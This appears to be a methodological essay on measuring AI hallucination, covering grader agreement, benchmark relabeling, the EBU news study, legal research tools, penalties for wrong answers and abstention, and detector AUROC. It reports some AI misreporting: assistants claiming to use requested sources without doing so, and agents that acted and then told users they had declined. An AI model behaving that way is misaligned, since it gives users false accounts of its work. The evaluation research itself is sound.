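Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI tools for legal research. Three people graded the answers, and a fourth then regraded 48 of them using only the written criteria, without seeing the first labels. The fourth grader gave the same label to 41 of the 48 (kappa 0.77). This suggests the criteria are clear enough for someone else to apply, although with so few answers the true agreement could be from about 73% to 93%.

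Kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because two graders who rely on the same outdated reference book will make the same mistakes. It is also a poor measure of the gap between the hallucination rates two graders report. In each of these invented cases, two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers.

| First grader flags | Second grader flags | Both flag | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.61 |
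| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 45 | 45 | 40 | 0.80 |

Kappa is almost the same in the first two rows, but in the second row one grader's hallucination rate is twice the other's. Kappa is higher in the third row only because hallucinations are more common. A study should therefore publish each grader's rate along with kappa.

### Reopening the labels of QAGS-C and SummEval

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for mistakes in the original labels. The team asked the models to find information in each summary that the article didn't support, quote the passage and give a reason. In QAGS-C, both models agreed with the original label on 194 of the 235 summaries, and the team re-examined the other 41. SummEval had 242 conflicts, and the team re-examined the first 100.

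Two of the researchers adjudicated the conflicts, working separately at first. They agreed on 87.8% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of the SummEval ones, then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they decided the label by a vote that counted their own two judgments, the original label and the two models' labels.

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts reopened | 41 | 100 |
| Original label overturned | 22 | 78 |
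| Changed from faithful to hallucinated | 16 | 56 |
| Changed from hallucinated to faithful | 6 | 22 |
| Both models opposed the original label | 21 | 63 |
| Adjudicators sided with both models against it | 15 | 55 |

With the new QAGS-C labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that a single round of human labeling can make models look worse at detecting hallucinations than they are.

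That may be true, but reopening only the conflicts made a rise in accuracy very likely. GPT-5 Mini had matched the original label on just eight of the 41 reopened summaries, so almost any new set of labels would have raised its accuracy. If the adjudicators had tossed a coin for each summary, GPT-5 Mini's expected accuracy would have been 91.3%, slightly above the result they reached. Gemini's gain is well above what coin tosses would give. Nobody reopened the 194 summaries on which everyone agreed, so any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators remain.

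The adjudicators also saw reasons for the models' labels but not for the original ones. Every conflict included at least one vote for "hallucinated", and the adjudicators chose that label for 34 of the 41 QAGS-C summaries and 73 of the 100 SummEval ones. They may have found real errors, or a model's explanation of a suspicious passage may have persuaded them. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons could have influenced the adjudicators.

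The adjudicators also had no written definition of hallucination beyond the models' short prompt. They used their own ideas of it, so some overturned labels may reflect a stricter standard rather than a mistake. In SummEval, for example, both models flagged 34 summaries that all three experts had given full marks, and the adjudicators agreed with the models on all of them. The experts probably missed some errors, but a stricter standard would also produce this result.

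A fairer test would mix in summaries that everyone had agreed on, hide the labels and reasons, and use the original instructions. Feng and colleagues did part of this by hiding the stored answers from their annotators.

### How much of the EBU's 45% was fabrication?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

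The ratings covered accuracy, direct quotes, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant issue had clear evidence. This check could remove false alarms but could not find problems the journalists had missed. The journalists knew their own organizations' reporting well, though some of their employers had a stake in the result. CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, was suing OpenAI over copyright.

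Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy, including the accuracy of quotes, at 20% and missing context at 14%. These percentages overlap because an answer could have several problems.

None of these categories counts fabrication separately. In its press release, EBU (2025) says the 20% includes both "hallucinated details and outdated information". In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, this would be a factual error but not a hallucination if it matched the training data.

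The ratings of quotes come closer to measuring hallucination. Of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes, or under 5% of all answers. But these problems include real quotes that an assistant reworded or attributed to the wrong person. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer contained two quotes that appeared in none of its sources and a third that it had altered.

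Some assistants also invented links, which counts as a sourcing problem. Giving no links to specific pages counts too, and 42% of Gemini's answers had none. That is about 280 answers, or a third of all answers with significant sourcing problems.

The journalists' ratings therefore imply that seriously misleading invented facts or quotes affected at most 20% of answers, and probably fewer. Invented links would add to this, but the published figures don't show how many. Counting every claim that its cited source doesn't support would give another figure.

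The definition also changes which assistant looks worst. The last two columns below come from EBU's raw counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts wrong | Quotes wrong, out of answers with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18.4% | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 19.9% | 10.7% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16.3% | 10.6% |

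Gemini performed worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors when errors in quotes are excluded. The prompt may have contributed to its sourcing problems, because each question began by asking for the broadcaster's own sources to be used where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made wrong or uncheckable claims about sources, such as "according to RTVE and other sources". EBU suggests that Gemini may have been claiming to follow the instruction without doing so.

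### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues' study also depends on a broad definition. The team tested three tools that search a legal database and then write an answer from the results: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They publicly registered 202 questions before testing. Some concerned recent changes in the law or issues on which courts disagree, and 22 contained a false premise.

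They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support a key point. They labeled refusals and correct answers without citations "incomplete".

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |
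| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same error rate per word as before, about 26% would have failed instead of 17%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' failure rates.

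LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, meaning that each link leads to a real document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. The citation meets LexisNexis's standard but not the researchers'. They point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still be "hallucination-free" in the company's sense.

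Few of the errors seem to have been outright inventions. Magesh and colleagues say the tools only occasionally produced text that was unrelated to, or materially different from, the documents they had found. Among Westlaw's hallucinated answers, 61% involved faulty reasoning, such as reporting a defendant's argument as the court's decision. These errors are serious for a lawyer, but readers who take "hallucination" to mean made-up cases would misunderstand the 33%.

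Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, from May 2024, which tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. In a statement reproduced in *New Findings* (Price, 2024), the company said that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product for researching cases and statutes, and that researchers should work with the industry to set definitions. The company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, but it then granted access. When tested, the Westlaw tool had a higher hallucination rate than Ask Practical Law AI.

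Thomson Reuters responded to the new results by saying that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never asked. In the company's tests, two lawyers grade each answer, and a more senior lawyer settles disagreements. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that an update in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems.

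In the published article, Magesh and colleagues reply that they never meant to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask. They aimed to test claims that searching a database had solved the problem, and difficult questions are appropriate for that. They also say that their results don't cover the later version of LexisNexis's tool.

Both sides can be right on this point, because a tool could be 90% accurate on customers' usual questions and still hallucinate on a third of harder ones. The study is good evidence that the tools of early 2024 made frequent mistakes on difficult questions, but it doesn't show how often they erred in a lawyer's everyday work. The companies' figures might, but outsiders can't check them without the questions and graded answers.

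### How many answers people can check

Human checking is slow and expensive. In the EBU study, 271 journalists reviewed about 3,060 answers, or about 11 each. Magesh and colleagues had to paste every question into the legal tools by hand, and LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access. At Min and colleagues' rate of $4 per biography, checking 7,700 biographies would cost about $31,000 for each model tested. Vectara's detector automatically scores about 7,700 summaries per model.

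Small samples leave wide margins of error. The table shows the 95% interval when checkers find hallucinations in 5% of a random sample.

| Answers checked | Hallucinated | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 500 | 25 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 4,326 (as in SimpleQA) | 216 | 4.4% to 5.7% |
| 7,700 (as on Vectara's leaderboard) | 385 | 4.5% to 5.5% |

Even if checkers find no hallucinations in 200 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

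Comparisons need even larger samples. If a new model halves the rate from 5% to 2.5%, checkers need about 900 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The BBC had 362 answers from an earlier study and 237 from the new one. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so accuracy may not have improved.

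These margins assume that the answers are independent of one another. The EBU study's 2,709 answers covered only 30 questions, and some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Adding more broadcasters gives a more precise result for those 30 questions but does little to show how common such issues are in answers about other news.

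A large sample of answers graded by an automatic judge has a small margin of error, but that margin doesn't include the judge's mistakes, which can make a low hallucination rate look nearly twice as high. When that happens, accurate human checkers would usually get closer to the true rate with only 200 answers.

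## Scoring that separates wrong answers from declined ones

To combine the counts of right, wrong and declined answers into one score, an evaluator has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a declined one. The usual rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a declined one and −*L* for a wrong one, where *L* is the error penalty.

### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. If the model answers, it gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it scores:

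*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

If it abstains, it scores 0. Answering is better when the average is above 0, which happens when:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold, *t*. It is 50% when *L* is 1, 75% when *L* is 3 and 90% when *L* is 9. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when *L* is 1, because it would gain 0.2 points on average. It should abstain when *L* is 3, because it would lose an average of 0.6 points by answering.

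Accuracy is the case where *L* is 0. The threshold is then also 0, because a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing an early version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday. If the model guesses a date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, whereas "I don't know" always scores 0. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses therefore ranks higher than one that declines to answer.

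Most well-known tests work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that popular leaderboards use, and only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, though not much. Under its rubric, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than an invented answer.

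Researchers write the same rule on different scales. In their prompts, Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − *t*, 0 and −*t*. Both scales have the same threshold as the penalty scale, so the best decision is the same on all three. But with *L* at 9, a gap of 0.10 between two models on the penalty scale is only 0.01 on the other two.

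### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's post compares two of its own models on SimpleQA. The last two rows follow from the first three.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right, out of attempts | 24% | 46% |
| Net score (*L* = 1) | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, is 2 points higher on accuracy, but its rate of wrong answers is 49 points higher. The two models therefore tie when 49 × *L* equals 2, or when *L* is about 0.04. Above that, the newer model scores higher, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer it.

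The same calculation works for any two models when one gives more right answers and more wrong answers than the other. The break-even penalty is the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong answers. It is often more informative than either model's score, because readers can compare it with their own view of how heavily a wrong answer should count.

The 49-point fall in errors came with a 51-point rise in abstentions and a 2-point fall in accuracy. These totals alone can't show whether the newer model could answer more questions correctly if it didn't abstain. In a better test, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, first with the question alone and then with an instruction always to make a best guess. Their paper calls the newer model GPT-5-mini.

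| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models had to guess, their error rates were less than 3 points apart, so almost all of the newer model's advantage came from declining to answer rather than from knowing more facts.

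GPT-5-mini chose well which questions to decline. When given only the question, it was right in about 43% of its attempts. Telling it to guess added about 62 attempts per 100 questions but only about 6 right answers. If its accuracy on the questions it already attempted stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of those it had previously declined. A model that declined questions at random would have lost far more right answers.

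### Three leaders on one test

AA-Omniscience has three main measures, and each favors a different kind of model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers fully correctly. The net score is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by all questions and multiplied by 100, so partly right answers count as zero. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right.

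The net score uses an *L* of 1, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the models this value. They prompt the models to answer only if confident and tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate. The approximate values in the table are calculated from the published ones.

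| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% (1st) | 46 (3rd) | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 54 (1st) | 11% (2nd) | about 5% |

Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%. It wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered at most about half the questions correctly.

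Fable and Carbon score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is roughly 0.5. Fable may be better for someone who can easily check the answers, and so loses little from a wrong one, but Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who will act on them unchecked.

Fable's hallucination rate of about 69% means that when Fable fails to give a fully right answer, it gives a wrong one about 69% of the time, not that 69% of all its answers are false. The denominator is the number of questions the model fails to answer correctly, which shrinks as the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If a later version answers 25 of the 30 declined questions correctly and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 20 out of 25, or 80%, although the model makes the same 20 errors and its net score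 rises from 30 to 55.

A model can also lead on this measure while knowing very little. Before version 1.1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%, and the next lowest rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B has about 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can't know the answers to many expert questions, so it must have declined nearly all of them. The rate is useful for measuring how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer. But it doesn't measure how often users will see a false answer, which is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong.

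### A mitigation that lowers accuracy

Developers who judge their models by accuracy have a reason to reject changes that make the models decline more questions. Kalai and colleagues tested this with the mitigation in which a model answers twice and abstains if it finds the answers inconsistent. They applied it to four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using default settings.

They scored each model with the rule hidden, as in most tests, and then with the rule stated in the prompt. They call a question with a stated rule an open rubric. The stated rule gave the share of a point an abstention would earn, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, corresponding to *L* values of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives each model's average score per question, without and then with the mitigation.

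| Model | Accuracy, rule hidden | *L* = 1, rule hidden | Accuracy, rule stated | *L* = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

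The mitigation lowers every model's accuracy when the rule is hidden, but raises every score when the rule is stated, including the scores at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the mitigation, while ordinary accuracy discourages them.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, that penalizing errors is enough to make the mitigation look good, even if nobody tells the model about the penalty. With the rule hidden and *L* at 1, the mitigation raises all four scores, and it raises GPT-5's more than it does with the rule stated. The break-even penalties with the rule hidden are about 0.2 for GPT-5, 0.3 for Claude, 0.4 for Grok and 0.5 for Gemini, so the mitigation would raise all four scores at any penalty above about 0.5.

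The two accuracy columns also compare different procedures. When the stated threshold is 0, the prompt tells the model never to abstain, which rules out a mitigation based on abstention. Kalai and colleagues instead asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. The score without the mitigation is the average of those same two answers, so any skill at choosing between them produces a gain. The gains of 1 or 2 points are real, but they come from this choice, which would probably raise accuracy with the rule hidden as well.

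Stating the rule changes how the models answer. Claude's accuracy without the mitigation rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess. Given only the question, it had declined about a third of the time, so ordinary accuracy made it look much less knowledgeable than GPT-5. With the instruction to guess, the accuracy gap between them shrank from 12 points to 4. With *L* at 1, stating the rule raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 because Grok made fewer bad guesses.

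The best argument for open rubrics is that a model told the scoring rule can adjust its caution to each test, so one model can in principle do well at both *L* = 0 and *L* = 9. If the rule is hidden, the model has to settle on one level of caution for every test, and a level that suits *L* = 0 will do badly at *L* = 9.

All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the mitigation, they all scored below 0 with *L* at 3 and at 9, which is worse than the 0 they would have scored by declining every question.

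Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hidden rules are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model that declines uncertain questions when the prompt states a penalty of 3 may still guess when the prompt contains only the question. Open-rubric scores measure what a model can do when given the penalty, but a test with the question alone is a better guide to what users will see.

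### Do models follow the stated rule?

The main published challenge to open rubrics is Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three training stages of each of four model families. The main comparison used 500 short factual questions. One version of the prompt stated only the rule, and another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the models' average abstention rates.

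| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

If the models had followed the rule, abstention would have risen from left to right wherever it was below 100%. The extra line raised it by 71 points at the 75% threshold, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered it. Other changes in wording also affected abstention. Two paraphrases of the same rule at 75% produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that merely permitted abstention, without a threshold, produced 55%.

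A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its chance of being right against the penalty for a wrong answer. On 40% of questions, one model also declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent unless the stated threshold changed the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

A model could fail because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right, or because it doesn't apply the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 models averaged 0.04. They barely used the threshold even when told the probability, although some also weighed their own opinion of the answer.

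Moon's models are much weaker than those in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, all of which did abstain more at higher thresholds. The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Moon cites a study in which large models responded to the threshold, but not accurately. GPT-4o, for instance, declined 47% of questions when the rule made answering worthwhile at any chance of being right above 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, so their average scores fell far below 0 on the hardest questions. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain changed almost nothing.

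An instruction can also fail because the model misjudges its own knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule supplies an incentive but no information about the model's chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of Kalai and colleagues' paper, describes a model that was instructed to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

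Moon also tried having a program, instead of the model, decide whether to give an answer. The model answers every question, and Moon then asks it in a new chat whether the answer is correct. The program, calibrated on questions with known answers, converts the probability the model assigns to "yes" into an estimated chance that the answer is right. The program releases the answer only if this estimate exceeds the threshold.

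| | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, outside program | 46% | 17% | 4% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Questions answered, "I abstain" line | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 82% | 84% | 81% |

The program is designed to respond to the threshold. At 50% it scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" line, but at 75% the two were too close to separate. The program also depends on suitable questions for tuning. When Moon tuned it on quiz questions and used it on PopQA, a different set of factual questions, at the 75% threshold it scored worse than declining every question would have.

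Training one of the models to follow thresholds helped less than one might expect. After Moon trained it on thresholds of 50% and 90%, it declined 99% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 90% of the questions. An open rubric therefore needs testing with several wordings and thresholds before anyone can treat a model's abstentions as a response to the stakes.

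### Choosing the penalty

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They consider the net score's *L* of 1 better than accuracy, but not right for everything.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared products that answer questions from a customer's documents, using a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. They tested products from Google, OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai, their own employer, with 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, each asked three times. They gave every product the same 1,000 web documents, one for each question, but not the scoring rule.

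For 18 of the questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions and counted any answer as wrong, even a true one, because the product could only have got it from the underlying model's memory. In effect, they scored those 18 questions for faithfulness and the other 982 for factuality. The table gives their published scores. The figures in brackets, calculated from their counts, treat true answers to the 18 questions as right.

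| Product | Accuracy | *L* = 1 | *L* = 4 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.968 | 0.916 (0.938) | 0.793 (0.848) | 0.588 (0.698) |
| OpenAI | 0.948 | 0.925 (0.929) | 0.862 (0.872) | 0.757 (0.777) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 0.840 (0.844) | 0.767 (0.777) | 0.645 (0.665) |

Google's product leads on accuracy because it almost never declines to answer. In the published scores, OpenAI's leads at every wrong-answer penalty from 1 to 9, and CustomGPT.ai's overtakes Google's somewhere between 4 and 9. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, this change in ranking comes from penalizing errors properly.

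Much of it comes from the 18 questions. Google's product answered them in 53 of 54 attempts, and 33 of those answers were true. If those true answers count as right, Google's product still leads when *L* is 1, OpenAI's overtakes it only when *L* is nearly 2, and CustomGPT.ai's stays behind Google's even when *L* is 9. When the penalty is high, the way fewer than 2% of the questions are scored can determine the order.

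That decision is defensible for this kind of product. A company that asks about its own contracts wants answers from the contracts, and a model's memory won't contain them. In that setting, Do Rosario and colleagues expect a product that never declines will invent answers, although they didn't test this. But a reader told only that wrong answers lose 4 points would not guess that some answers scored as wrong were true.

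Large penalties also magnify grading mistakes. If a judge marks a right answer as wrong, the model loses the point it earned and incurs the penalty, so its score falls by 1 + *L*. In Wei and colleagues' check, SimpleQA's judge rejected about 1.6% of right answers. For a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, that is about one answer, which lowers its score by about 2 points when *L* is 1 and by almost 10 when *L* is 9. Moon found the same sensitivity to grading mistakes at the 90% threshold, where regrading about three of each model's 500 replies would have erased the outside program's advantage over the "I abstain" line.

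When the rule is hidden from the model, evaluators don't have to choose one penalty. If they publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, readers can calculate the score for any *L*. With an open rubric, each penalty needs its own run, because a model told that errors lose 1 point might have answered differently if told they lose 9.

### Declining everything

A program that replies "I don't know" to every question scores 0, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so this program would have ranked fourth, with a hallucination rate of 0%.

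Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the net score that rarely matters in practice, since even their most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The rule is arguably working as intended. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, users would be better off without a model that gives more wrong answers than right ones. At the 75% threshold, where each error subtracts 3 points, all 12 of Moon's models scored below 0 without the "I abstain" line.

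The main weakness of the net score is that models can get a 0 in different ways. A model that gets half of the questions right and half wrong scores 0, and so does one that gets 10% right, 10% wrong and declines the rest. Publishing accuracy next to the net score distinguishes these cases.

A test can also pair questions that a model should answer with matching ones that it should decline. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that use tools. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a small change gives it a reason to stop, such as two sources that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

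### What counts as declining?

All these scores depend on the grader recognizing abstentions. With the rule stated but no "I abstain" line, Moon's grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions. Only 13% of replies declared the abstention in their first sentence, and the grader judged that the other 8% made no real attempt at an answer. For three of the four model families, almost every abstention was undeclared, so a search for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence would have found almost none. One further model abstained in 20% of its replies according to the grader but in 1% according to the phrase search.

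When *L* is 3, an abstention and a wrong answer differ by 3 points, so the method of recognizing abstentions can affect the score more than everything else. For one of Moon's models, two versions of the same score differed by 0.31, and 0.27 of that came from how they recognized abstentions.

Another unclear case is an agent that doesn't act and doesn't tell anyone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that in almost 18% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but also gave no sign that anything was wrong. They count this as a failure because the user has nothing to act on. They then rescored all 17 models twice, first giving silent inaction half credit and then full credit.

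| Model | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (1st) | 67.0% (1st) | 74.7% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% (2nd) | 61.6% (2nd) | 64.1% (5th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% (4th) | 59.0% (3rd) | 65.5% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% (tied 13th) | 51.4% (tied 10th) | 62.7% (tied 7th) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.5% (16th) | 45.5% (16th) | 57.6% (13th) |

Half credit left the order almost unchanged: the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.958. Under full credit, the correlation fell to 0.809. Kimi K2.5 gained 24 points because it had been silent in 38% of these runs. Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 5 because it usually explained why it had stopped. It fell from a virtual tie for first place to more than 10 points behind.

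Full credit is hard to justify when a user is waiting for the assistant's reply, but more reasonable if the only concern is preventing damage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite problem in 2.6% of runs, where the agent carried out the action and then told the user it had declined. A grader that read only the final message would have counted those runs as correct abstentions.

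## Why rankings of hallucination detectors depend on the labels

A hallucination rate can be right even if many of the labels behind it are wrong, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. Wrong labels affect tests of detectors more, because these tests compare a detector's score for each answer with that answer's label. If the mistakes in the labels follow a pattern, a detector that follows the same pattern will look better than it is.

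### How four detectors score an answer

Perplexity measures uncertainty using the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. It is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it is 1/√(0.9 × 0.4), or 1.67.

For semantic entropy, the model answers the same question several times and an entailment model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is 0 if all the answers fall into one group, and it rises as they spread over more groups. An even split between two groups gives 0.69.

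Eigenscore also compares several answers, but it uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The score is higher when the hidden states differ more from answer to answer. eRank needs only one answer and estimates how many independent directions the hidden states of that answer's tokens occupy.

Researchers calculate AUROC by comparing a detector's scores with labels, which usually come from a string-matching rule or a judge model. If the labels were perfect, the result would be the detector's true AUROC.

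### When wrong labels change the order

Santilli and colleagues worked out what labeling mistakes do to a detector's AUROC. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, they only blur the result. Let *a* be the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

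If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Every detector's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is more than 1. But the gaps between detectors shrink, so chance can swap two of them on a small test set.

Labeling mistakes are more serious when they share a cause with the detector's scores. For example, a detector might use only answer length and treat longer answers as more suspect. If three right answers have 2, 5 and 30 words, and three wrong ones have 3, 4 and 20, there are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The wrong answer is longer in four of those pairs, so the AUROC is 4/9, or 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

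Now suppose a string-matching rule marks the 30-word right answer as wrong because it is so long. That leaves two answers labeled right and four labeled wrong, and the answer labeled wrong is longer in six of the eight pairs. The AUROC rises to 0.75, although the detector is the same.

The same mistake can hurt a better detector. Suppose a second detector scores the right answers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, in order of length, and the wrong ones 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6.

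| Labels | AUROC of answer length | AUROC of the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 30-word right answer marked wrong | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| A random right answer marked wrong, on average | 0.46 | 0.79 |

One mistake caused by length puts the useless detector ahead. A random mistake preserves the order on average.

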